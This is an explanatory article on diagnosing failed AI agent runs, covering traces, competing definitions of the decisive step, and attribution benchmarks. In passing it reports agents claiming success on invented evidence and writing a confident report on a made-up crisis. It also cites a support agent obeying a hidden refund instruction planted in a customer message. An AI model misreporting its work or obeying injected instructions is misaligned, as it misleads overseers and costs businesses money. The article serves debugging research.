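# Explaining why an AI agent's run failed, and whether the explanation helps developers fix it

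## What an agent run records and what a developer can change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, seeing the result, and choosing the next action, until it declares the task done. Agents write software, answer customers, search the web and operate other programs. When an agent fails, an engineer may read the record of the run, or give it to a second language model, to work out which step went wrong, why, and what change would have prevented it. The resulting explanation may sound right without helping anyone repair the agent.

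### The parts of an agent

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides an agent into three components: the language model, the tools, and the ordinary code that connects them. This code is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. A tool can be a search engine, a command line, a database or a payment service. In each cycle, the scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and the arguments to give it. The scaffold then runs the tool and uses its output to build the next prompt. A step usually means one such cycle, though some datasets count every message as a step.

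An agent's success depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on the same 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of them in one scaffold and 45% in another. The models date from 2025, so the pass rates are old, but the model's age does not explain the gap between them.

Scaffolds also cause failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

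### What a trace holds and what it leaves out

A trajectory is the ordered sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run. A trace is the stored record of that trajectory. The difference matters for diagnosis because a trace can omit much of what the agent observed, though many engineers use the two words interchangeably.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a full trace. For the whole run, they record the task, the prompts, the available tools and the system's code. For each step, they record which agent acted, the complete input it received, what it wrote, and the tool's arguments, output and status. Everyday logs are less complete. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly include inputs, results, timing and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models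 read and write). Far fewer include the agent's stated reasoning, the permissions it had, or the links between one agent's work and another's.

The record may also omit the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, and the agent's closing message cannot establish that. A bare pass or fail records the outcome but not how the agent reached it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that final scores can hide shortcuts, scaffold limitations and even dangerous actions.

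Failures are harder to diagnose when the trace is missing fields. Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 failed runs, includes the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure. On their own set of 220 failures, the best method that used only the trace identified the same step as the human annotators in 30% of cases with the full trace, and in 17% after they removed the inputs and the system description.

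In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built simulated workflows in which one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, later components follow it faithfully, and the update succeeds on the wrong record. Five language models were asked where the fault began, and with the full trace they found the right step in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then cut the trace down to the generic fields of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. The models could still tell almost perfectly that a run had failed, but located the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Much of this drop is due to the study's design, because the main clue to the origin was the content of a single decision, which the reduced trace left out. Real failures often leave other clues. Still, a team's monitoring may reliably detect failures without storing anything that would explain them.

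### Why the cause is hard to find

Length is the most obvious obstacle. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had a median of 27 steps and a mean of 42. Hutter and Pradel cite a study of software agents in which the average run used between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes trajectories of 50 to 200 steps, most of whose text is irrelevant to any given failure. Some records are far longer, and nobody reads them from end to end. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, across many sessions.

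Chance also affects a run, because language models sample their output and the same request can lead to different tool calls and a different ending. Huo and colleagues point out that a developer looking at one failure may be unable to tell whether it reflects a defect in the agent, an unlucky sample or a passing condition in the environment. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, for which the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. If attempts are independent, a developer who restarts this agent after a failure without changing anything will see it succeed three times in four, so one successful run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

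Errors also surface late. Zhao and colleagues had two people review every failed run and mark the decisive step, the one they held responsible for the failure (definitions vary, and the choice matters). The median decisive step was step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one case, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program found no project there.

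Wang and colleagues also found that faults began early in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, with the median fault entering less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but an agent acted on it in only seven runs. A language model made these annotations and no human checked them, so they are weaker evidence than the coding-agent figures.

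The first error a reader finds in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *TRAJDEBUG* that a failed run often contains several errors, some of which the agent repairs and some of which do no harm. Zhao and colleagues also found at least one error, later overcome, in 71% of successful runs.

Many agent failures raise no alarm. A conventional program often halts with an error message near the fault, but an agent can finish normally with a wrong answer. *AgentRx* (2026) emphasizes that an agent's mistakes can also spread through the systems it touches before anyone observes them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents in one continuously running system. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page where news items should have been. The model read the page and wrote a confident analysis of a made-up crisis at the AI company Hugging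 Face, which the system delivered to its user as a routine digest. Every software test passed. In 26% of the failed coding-agent runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agent claimed success based on evidence it had invented.

### What can change, and what an explanation can offer

To improve future runs, a developer can change the prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. They can change what a tool does, the description of it that the model sees, or the output it returns. They can correct the knowledge source, which is the documents or data the agent consults. They can alter the scaffold, for example by adding a check before a risky action or a limit on repeated attempts. They can also replace or retrain the model.

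An explanation may say where the run went wrong, what went wrong there, why, and what to change. Much of the research deals only with where the run went wrong. This is called failure attribution, and it means identifying the step, and in a team of agents the agent, responsible for a failed run. Knowing what went wrong but not why can leave a developer unsure what to change. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs and found five kinds of origin behind it. Some checkers had approved an invented fact and others a correct solution to the wrong task, so a developer would have to give them different things to check.

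In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer sends back a pair of opened headphones that cost $120. The shop's current policy entitles her to a full refund, but a version withdrawn last year deducted 25% for opened goods. The agent reads her message, looks up the order and searches the shop's documents for the refund policy. At step 4 it opens the top result, which is the withdrawn version. It confirms the delivery date and the customer's identity, works out the deduction, and at step 9 calls the payment tool for $90. The tool returns a success code, and the agent reports that the refund is complete.

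Here are four explanations of that run, all of them true.

A developer who goes by the explanation *the payment was wrong* will add a safeguard to the payment step, perhaps by having the scaffold hold each refund until a separate check has recomputed the amount. This could catch wrong amounts whatever their cause, but the check needs its own access to the right policy. If it repeats the agent's search, it will find the same withdrawn document and approve the $90.

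If the explanation is *the agent opened the wrong document*, the obvious repair is to delete the withdrawn refund policy from the document store. The agent then gets refunds right, but if the store also holds an old warranty policy, the agent could still open that one.

*The search tool ranks old documents first.* With this explanation, the developer would change the tool's code to sort by date or filter out superseded versions. The change would also affect searches about warranties and shipping rules, and any other agent that uses the same tool. It could cause new errors, because an order placed before the policy changed may fall under the old terms, and the agent would then need the older document.

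*The prompt doesn't include an instruction to check dates.* The developer adds a sentence with that instruction. This takes almost no effort and works for stale documents from any source, as long as the documents are dated and the model always follows the instruction.

A developer cannot rank these repairs by reading the trace more closely, because their value depends on the requests the agent will get next, which one run does not contain. The trace may not even support all four explanations. The missing instruction does not correspond to any step, and to blame the ranking, a developer has to see the full list of search results. If the trace kept only the title of the opened document, it would not show whether the current policy was second on the list or absent from it.

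### Four results that are easy to confuse

Suppose that human annotators have marked step 4 as the decisive step of the refund run, and that a judge, a language model asked to read a trace and give a verdict on it, also picks step 4. A method's step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which its answer matches the annotators' label, as it does here. This match does little to show a developer what to repair, because the stale document, the search ranking and the missing instruction all become visible at step 4, and the judge's answer fits each of them equally well.

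Next, suppose a developer restores the run to the moment before step 4, gives the agent the current policy and lets it continue. The agent then pays $120. Turning one recorded failure into a success by changing something within that run is called run rescue. It is good evidence that the document mattered, provided the agent would not have opened the right one anyway on a second try. But the change applies only to this run, so the next customer with opened headphones will still get too little.

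An agent fix is a lasting change to the prompt, tools, knowledge, scaffold or model that improves later runs. Huo and colleagues similarly distinguish repair within a task from improvement across tasks. Developers need to test a fix on held-out tasks, which they did not use to make or choose the change. For the refund agent, these would include other products, other policies and some orders that the old terms still govern.

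Whether an explanation helps a human developer has to be measured separately, by comparing engineers who have the explanation with engineers who don't, on the same broken agent, as Hutter and Pradel did with twelve participants and an interactive debugger. An engineer told only that the payment at step 9 was wrong might read backwards from there, notice the search results and repair the ranking within the hour, even though the annotators had named step 4. Another engineer, correctly told that the trouble began at step 4, might delete one document and close the ticket without fixing the ranking.

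## What it means for a step to cause a failure

The annotators in the refund example marked step 4, where the agent opened the withdrawn policy. Under another published definition, they would have marked step 9, where it paid. All the definitions depend on a counterfactual, a claim about how the run would have ended if something in it had been different. Researchers disagree about what to change, how the run continues after the change, and which step to choose when several qualify.

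### Four definitions

In the formulas below, τ is a failed trajectory, t is a step number, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

The best-known definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who built the Who&When collection. They take a mistaken action, replace it with a correct one, leave everything before it alone and adjust what follows. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

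decisive step = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(fix(τ, t)) = 0 }

Here fix(τ, t) is the run with the mistake at step t corrected. In the refund run, step 4 is the decisive step because opening the current policy there leads to a payment of $120, and the agent made no earlier mistake.

The formula is ambiguous about how much changes when Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Suppose the agent had also misspelled the customer's name at step 2, which affected nothing else. If the adjustment covers every later step, fixing the spelling makes the run succeed, because the agent now opens the right policy too, and the harmless misspelling counts as decisive. If it covers only the consequences of the misspelling, step 4 is still the decisive step. In practice, the annotators looked for the most severe mistake, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

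*HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that could be replaced to make the run succeed, with the agent redoing every later step. The step need not be a mistake, so this definition can pick an earlier step than definitions that require a mistake do. For example, the refund agent's search at step 3 was reasonable, but a search for "refund policy, current version" might have found the right document, so step 3 could be the root cause.

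Chen and colleagues look instead for the moment when it became too late. If C(t) is the set of all feasible ways for the run to continue after step t, then

decisive step = min { t : Z(τ₁…ₜ + c) = 1 for every c in C(t) }

where τ₁…ₜ is the run up to and including step t. After opening the withdrawn policy, the refund agent could still have noticed its date and searched again, so failure was not inevitable at step 4. It became inevitable at step 9, when the money went out, or later still if the payment tool would have let the agent send the missing $30.

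Chen and colleagues also have a rule about roles that the formula leaves out. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error, the checker is responsible under this rule, at the step where it missed the error. A third agent might still have caught the error later, so the checker's step is not always the one where failure became inevitable. To apply the rule, an annotator has to know what each agent was supposed to do.

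*AgentRx* defines the critical step as the first unrecoverable failure, and elsewhere as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. If F is the set of steps at which something went wrong, the second version amounts to

decisive step = min { t in F : the agent does not recover from t }

A step that an agent does not recover from is not always one that it cannot recover from. The refund agent did not recover from step 4, although it could have until step 9. One of the examples in *AgentRx* seems to test only whether the agent did recover. In a run from Who&When, a web-browsing agent failed to open some documents at step 3, and the Who&When annotators marked that failure. The *AgentRx* annotators marked step 33. By then the coordinating agent had switched to a file-handling agent, which downloaded a paper and then tried to read it from a path that did not exist. *AgentRx* describes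 recovery from there as impossible, but the file was on the disk, and the agent could presumably have carried on by looking up where it had saved it.

Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, turns the run into a graph. Each action is a node, and an arrow leads from one action to another that depends on it. If e is the node where the error surfaces and A(e) is the set of nodes from which arrows lead to e, then

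root cause = min { v in A(e) : correcting v prevents e }

For the refund run, e is the payment and the root cause is step 4. The graph should rule out some steps, such as the identity check, which doesn't affect the amount. But Wang also draws an arrow between consecutive actions by the same agent, so when one agent does all the work, every earlier step has a path to the error and none can be ruled out.

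| Source | Decisive step | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Earliest mistake whose correction brings success | Step 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Earliest step after which every continuation fails | Step 9, or later if the agent could send the missing $30 |
| *AgentRx* | Earliest failure from which the agent does not recover | Step 4, or step 9 if "does not" means "cannot" |
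| Wang | Earliest node whose correction prevents the error | Step 4 |

Methods disagree about whether to blame the step that set the run on the wrong path or the last step where it could have recovered. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing search agents, tells its judge to choose the step that set the wrong path, on the grounds that the agent could in principle have recovered later in almost every failed run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) chooses the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the outcome. When several steps qualify, the judge in *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each one explains the failure, regardless of its position in the run.

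Shah describes a support agent that reads a customer message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, and then calls the refund tool. Shah considers it a category error to blame the tool call, because it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier. But if the agent could still have reversed that decision before making the call, failure becomes inevitable only at the call under Chen and colleagues' formula.

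### Failures that do not fit

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) distinguish an omission, in which the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, from a harmful action, which puts the goal out of reach. They used simulated airline and retail service tasks in which success depends only on the final state of a database, so they could compute, after each change an agent made, whether the correct actions could still produce the right state.

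In one failure by omission, an airline agent looked up the customer's details and then handed the case to a human without changing the reservation as the task required. None of its actions made the goal impossible to reach, so Naagarajan and Streif mark the hand-off as the decisive step purely by convention. They often had to do this, since only about one in nine of their failures contained a harmful action that they could verify. Chen and colleagues' formula also selects the end of the run, which shows a developer that the agent gave up but not why.

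An error that the agent later corrects is less of a problem if the definition excludes it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) excludes such errors by requiring that the error remain unrepaired when the run ends. Suppose the refund agent opens the withdrawn policy at step 4, notices the date, opens the current policy, and then sends $120 to the wrong customer. The decisive step is now the payment, but a judge that reads from the start and stops at the first mistake will still choose step 4.

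A failure is harder to attribute to a step when two errors are each enough to cause it. Suppose the agent misreads the price as $100 at step 2, opens the withdrawn policy at step 4, and pays $75. Correcting only the price makes it pay $90, and correcting only the policy makes it pay $100, so the run still fails either way. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would rescue the run. This run therefore has no decisive step, even though the developer has to fix both errors.

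Two errors can also cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the agent must check the date of any policy it uses, but at step 7 it approves the withdrawn policy without checking. Correcting either step 4 or step 7 would prevent the failure. Choosing the earliest such step assigns all the blame to step 4, while choosing the latest assigns it all to step 7.

### Dividing the blame between steps

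The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used it to compare whole agents, and Shah applies it to single steps. Shah keeps some steps as they happened in the failed run, lets the agent decide the others again, and measures how often the new runs fail. If S is the set of steps kept, v(S) is the probability that a new run fails.

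In the refund example, suppose that on a fresh attempt the agent opens the withdrawn policy 50% of the time and skips the date check 40% of the time, independently, and that the refund is wrong only if it does both. Then

- v(neither step held) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- v(step 4 held) = 0.40
- v(step 7 held) = 0.50
- v(both held) = 1

Adding step 4 first raises the probability of failure by 0.20, from 0.20 to 0.40. Adding it after step 7 raises the probability by 0.50, from 0.50 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.35. Step 7 raises the probability by 0.30 if added first and by 0.60 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.20 to 1. Step 7 gets the larger share because skipping the check was the less common error.

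When each step is tested separately, the two effects do not add up to the 0.80 being explained. If the other error is held in place, the effects are 0.50 and 0.60, which total 1.10. If the other step is decided again, they are 0.20 and 0.30, which total 0.50. If the agent almost never makes either error on a fresh attempt, the first total approaches 2 and the second approaches 0, while each Shapley value approaches one half.

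Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about 0. The total was 0.909, and the true value is 0.91. So the estimates are accurate when the structure is known, though this process is far simpler than a real agent's run.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) rejects Shapley credit for failed runs and looks for the first error instead. A failed run gets a reward of zero, so the credits must sum to zero, and Shapley credit may penalize an agent that tried to repair the damage along with the one that caused it. Shah's version avoids the zero total because it divides a rise in the probability of failure. But if the agent would otherwise make neither of two errors, each gets half the blame both when they cause failure only together and when either is enough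 alone. A developer can prevent the failure by fixing one error in the first case but must fix both in the second.

### When the same state sometimes leads to success

Suppose a developer restores the refund run to the moment after step 4 ten times, and in three of those runs the agent notices the old date and pays the right amount. Failure was not inevitable at that point. Under a strict reading of Chen and colleagues' formula, though, failure would hardly ever be inevitable before an irreversible action, because a model that samples its output nearly always has some small chance of rechecking the policy just before it pays.

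Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, therefore replace inevitability with a probability. If hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, its value is the chance that this agent succeeds from there with the steps it has left:

V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, agent, remaining steps)

A step's share of the blame is the drop in the agent's chance of success at that step, V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), divided by its chance at the start, V(h₀). The shares add up to 1 because a failed run ends with a value of 0. A negative share means the step raised the chance of success, so the run partly recovered.

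Suppose the refund agent has a 60% chance of success before step 4. That chance falls to 30% when it opens the withdrawn policy at step 4, to 10% when it works out the deduction at step 8, and to 0% when it pays at step 9. Step 4 then gets half the blame, step 8 a third and step 9 a sixth. Shen and colleagues would call step 4 decisive because it has the largest drop. They define the point of no return as the first step from which the chance of success stays below a threshold. Their threshold is 15%, with an allowance for sampling error, so the point of no return here would be step 8. A developer can read both steps from the same curve of success chances and no longer has to choose between them.

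Shah's latest-step rule is less stable with these success rates. It counts a step if deciding it afresh has an effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The agent succeeds 30% of the time from just before step 8, which the developer could detect with a modest number of replays. It succeeds 10% of the time from just before step 9, which takes more replays to detect. The step that the rule blames could therefore depend on how many replays the developer runs.

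Shen and colleagues measured such curves for 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarting the agent an average of 331 times per run. In 17 of the runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent's chances fell gradually over many steps. When the researchers simulated repeating the measurement, they found the same decisive step only 28% of the time. A single step number is therefore a poor summary of most of these failures, even if someone chooses it carefully.

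The values also depend on the agent, because a step that greatly lowers one agent's chance of success may barely affect a stronger agent's. They depend on the step limit too. Shen and colleagues remeasured ten of the runs, giving each restart the full 100 steps instead of only those that remained, and the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them.

### A benchmark that accepts several answers

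People may also disagree about the cause because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two analysts, one of whom expects a team of agents to search the web first while the other is happy for it to start by writing code. They will mark different steps, and both can defend their choice. In and colleagues therefore define the answer as a set of steps, each with a reason:

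F(τ) = { (t₁, r₁), …, (tₖ, rₖ) }

The MP-Bench benchmark contains 289 runs by teams of agents. Three annotators, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently reviewed every run. They marked each step they thought had caused the failure and wrote down why and what the agent should have done. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked. Two annotators marked another 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%.

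These figures probably overstate the disagreement about causes. Annotators could mark any number of steps, so a strict annotator and a lenient one would differ even if they agreed on the main cause. In and colleagues also deliberately gave no guidance on what perspective to take. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators one definition and asked for one step. The annotators' independent first choices reached an agreement of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a shared definition probably removes some of the disagreement, though an agreement of 0.64 means much of it remains.

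In and colleagues then ranked the steps of each run by how many annotators had marked them. They also asked six language models about each run three times and built a ranking from each model's answers. They scored these rankings from 0 to 1, giving more credit for placing the most widely marked steps near the top. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on the longer runs, by a hand-built team of agents, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, by automatically assembled teams. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31, respectively. Pooling answers from three different models worked better than asking one model three times.

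In and colleagues conclude that language models had seemed bad at failure attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The scores don't prove this, because a ranking can earn partial credit and step accuracy allows none. The scores also don't show whether a step that only one annotator marked reflects a different perspective or a mistake.

### Where the error appears and what to edit

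Developers can agree on which step caused a failure and still not know which part of the system to change, as the four possible repairs for the refund agent showed. That failure arguably began before the run, when someone withdrew a policy but left the file in the document store. A definition that only chooses among the agent's steps cannot identify that earlier cause. *LongRCA Bench* goes a little way towards separating the two questions by recording the responsible role separately from the root step, so the agent held responsible need not be the one that produced the step.

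Knowing exactly which step caused a failure can be of little help in fixing it, as one of Shen and colleagues' coding runs shows. The agent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib when, at step 6, a routine file search led it to the wrong part of the code. Its success rate fell from 9 in 32 before that step to 0 in 32 after it. Nothing was wrong with the command itself, so the developer again could make several repairs, such as improving the search tool or adding a test that exposes the wrong diagnosis early. Some methods learn to identify the part the developer can edit directly, without first locating a step.

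A failure may also be easier to fix somewhere other than at its earliest cause. For the airline agent that handed its case to a human, the earliest cause may be how its developers trained the model, which is hard to change. They could more easily add a rule to the scaffold that blocks a hand-off until the agent has tried to change the reservation. But the rule would also delay customers who do need a human.

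## Automated diagnosis scored against human labels

Researchers disagree about how to define the decisive step, but they mostly test automated methods by measuring step accuracy against human labels. For teams of agents, they also report agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the method picks the same agent as the label. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve, because a method can identify the right agent but pick the wrong step.

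### The Who&When benchmark

Many of these tests use Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from failed runs on GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of research questions for general-purpose assistants. One subset contains 126 failed runs of at most ten steps each, for which a program assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other contains 58 failed runs of 5 to 130 steps by Magentic-One, a team of five agents that researchers designed by hand.

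Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they recorded one responsible agent, one decisive step and a reason in plain language, and flagged any label they were unsure about. They discussed the flagged labels until all three agreed, then each checked a colleague's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, which is a good reason to automate it.

### Three ways to prompt a judge

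The simplest method is to show the trace to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- All-at-once: the judge reads the task and the whole trace, then names an agent and a step in a single answer.
- Step-by-step: the judge sees the trace one step at a time and decides whether the latest step contains a mistake. It stops at the first step where it answers yes.
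- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then looks only at that half and divides it again, until one step is left.

The refund run from earlier shows how each method can fail. A step-by-step judge has to notice the old date on the policy at step 4, before it has seen any of the consequences. If it flags the wording of the search at step 3, it stops too early. A binary-search judge may choose the second half of the run because the $90 payment is there, which permanently rules out step 4. Its errors also compound. A run of 130 steps takes about seven decisions, so a judge that made each one correctly 80% of the time would find the right step in only 21% of such runs (0.8⁷). An all-at-once judge can connect the payment to the policy, but it has to pick one step out of a long text.

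In 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, the step-by-step strategy had the best step accuracy, at 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones. Random guessing would have scored 19.1% and 4.2%. The all-at-once strategy did worse than chance on the short runs, at 12.5% to 13.5%, but it was the best at naming the agent, with an accuracy of 51% to 55%. On the long runs, its answer was also within five steps of the label more often, 43% of the time compared with 34% for step-by-step.

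On the long runs, all-at-once used about 17,000 tokens per run and step-by-step about 88,000. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two, using all-at-once to identify the agent at fault and then step-by-step to check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long runs to 12.3% but used 149,000 tokens. On the longest runs, of more than 90 steps, all three basic strategies scored close to zero.

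*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists several later methods, including RAFFLES, in which a judge and an evaluator respond to each other, and CHIEF, in which a language model builds a graph of causes before choosing a step as the cause of the failure.

### Newer models and fuller traces

Newer models do much better with a plain prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five commercial models on part of Who&When. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on the short runs, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the long runs, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 had the best agent accuracy on the long runs, at 82.1%, but named the right step in only 35.7% of them.

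These percentages imply test sets of about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, roughly half of each subset. The top scores would then be 33 out of 63 on short runs and 11 out of 28 on long ones. Sampling error alone gives 95% ranges of about 40% to 64% and 24% to 58%, respectively. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the order of the leading models could easily change with another set of runs.

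High agent accuracy on the long runs doesn't necessarily show that a judge can diagnose failures. These runs all come from the same team of agents, and Zhang and colleagues labeled its web-browsing agent as the one at fault more often than any other. A judge could therefore beat random guessing by always naming that agent.

Better traces also help. The 220 fully traced failures from Chen and colleagues form the TraceElephant benchmark, which covers Magentic-One, automatically assembled teams and a single coding agent. Besides the three prompting strategies, the researchers tested an agent as the judge, which could look up fields in the trace as needed. The table shows step accuracy when the judge was also given the correct answer to the task.

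| Strategy | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 12.5% | 5.3% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step | 25.5% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| Judge that searches the trace | not tested | not tested | 30.3% |

All-at-once improved the most, and much of that improvement came from the extra information. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, its score fell to 16%, close to its score on the short runs in Who&When. The judge that searches the trace also did far worse without them. Removing only the inputs lowered all-at-once to 18%, and removing only the system description lowered it to 21%, so the inputs matter more. This makes sense because, without the inputs, a judge can't tell whether an agent misread good information or correctly used bad information.

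Step-by-step is better than all-at-once on Who&When but worse on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's longer traces make step-by-step prompts too long for a model to use fully, since each prompt repeats everything so far. The benchmarks' definitions probably matter too, because step-by-step stops at the first mistake. That suits Who&When's rule better than TraceElephant's, which often points to a later step.

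The judges were least accurate when the decisive step came early in the run, which is where developers most need help. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% when the labelled step fell in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. Magentic-One's decisive steps are concentrated near the beginning, where the agent that directs the others makes its plan. Developers can often find a late failure without help, because the evidence is close to the visible error.

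The judges also did worse without the correct answer. Step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% for the judge that searches the trace. Developers usually have the answer when they test an agent on prepared tasks, but rarely when an agent fails on a customer's request. Letting the judge replay parts of the run to check suspected errors added 3.0 points with the answer and 1.5 without it.

### Checking the run against rules

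A plain judge has to decide for itself what counts as a mistake. *AgentRx* describes a tool that first turns the agent's obligations into explicit checks, in four stages:

1. The tool converts the trace into a standard format.
2. A language model writes rules. Some apply to every run and come from the tool schemas, which specify what each tool accepts and returns, and from any written policy. Others apply to one run and come from the task and what has happened so far.
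3. The tool checks each step against the rules that apply to it and logs every violation with its evidence.
4. A judge reads the trace, the log and a checklist of failure categories. It names the first violation that is enough to explain the failure, and assigns a category. It can overrule the log.

Each rule C has a guard G, which determines whether the rule applies at step k, and an assertion Φ, which the step satisfies or violates. The log is then

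V = { (k, C, e) : G(k) = 1 and Φ(k) = violated }

where e is the evidence. In one example, a shop's agent looks up a product and tells the customer that there are 11 T-shirt options available. The rule's assertion recounts the options in the tool's output and compares the result with what the agent said.

For the refund agent, one rule might require the amount to match the current policy whenever the agent calls the payment tool. The agent breaks this rule at step 9. Another rule might require a policy to be in force whenever the agent opens it, and the agent breaks this one at step 4. If the language model writes only the first rule, the log shows no violation at step 4, and the judge is more likely to blame the payment.

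The AgentRx benchmark has 115 labelled failures from three sources. In 29, an agent serves simulated retail customers in the τ-bench test. Another 42 come from Flash, a system that diagnoses recurring incidents in live computer services, and 44 are Magentic-One runs taken from Who&When. The annotators first marked everything that went wrong in a run, then worked backwards from the end to find the critical step. They took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average.

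The table compares three judges based on GPT-5. The plain judge has only a prompt that describes the annotators' procedure. The full version also gets the log and the checklist, and names the step and category in a single answer. The last column gives the best result from any variant.

| Source | Median length | Plain judge | Full version | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 29 runs | 36 steps | 32.2% | 48.3% | 54.0% |
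| Flash, 42 runs | 3 steps | 80.9% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Magentic-One, 44 runs | 33 steps | 31.8% | 24.2% | 31.8% |

The rules helped on τ-bench, where the best variant found the right step in about six more of the 29 runs. They did not help on Flash, where the best variant used the checklist without the log, and they made the judge worse on Magentic-One. The most likely reason is that only τ-bench's retail agent has a written policy to turn into rules. In an open-ended web search, a language model has to guess the rules, and false alarms may distract the judge. On the 27 Magentic-One runs of at most 50 steps, writing new rules at every step raised accuracy from 42.0% to 46.9%, or about one more run.

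In the three domains *AgentRx* tested, its best variants improved accuracy in finding the step where a run failed by 21.8, 2.4 and 0 percentage points. The paper reports an absolute improvement of 23.6%, which Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* repeats, but this figure is probably the average of the relative gains, which were 68%, 3% and 0%. The researchers also chose the best variants using the same runs they report.

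The Magentic-One runs also have Who&When labels, and the two sets of annotators chose the same step in only 16 of the 44 runs. A judge that reproduced every Who&When label would therefore have a step accuracy of 36% on these runs under the AgentRx labels.

### Tracing back through a graph

Wang's AgentTrace does not use a language model for diagnosis. It builds the dependency graph described earlier and, starting at the visible error, follows the arrows backwards to collect every action that could have contributed, up to a set distance. It then ranks these candidates by a weighted score:

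score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Position measures how early the action came and how far it was from the error. Structure measures how many other actions are connected to it. Content is based on words such as "error" and "maybe", flow on where one agent hands over to another, and confidence on how sure the agent claimed to be. Wang chose the weights by trying different combinations on 50 runs set aside for tuning.

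In one of Wang's examples, a team of agents writes a function to calculate an average. At step 3, the coding agent types one equals sign where the language needs two. A reviewing agent approves the code at step 4, and the program crashes at step 5. GPT-4 identified step 5 as the cause, while AgentTrace correctly ranked step 3 first. AgentTrace takes 0.12 seconds per trace, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

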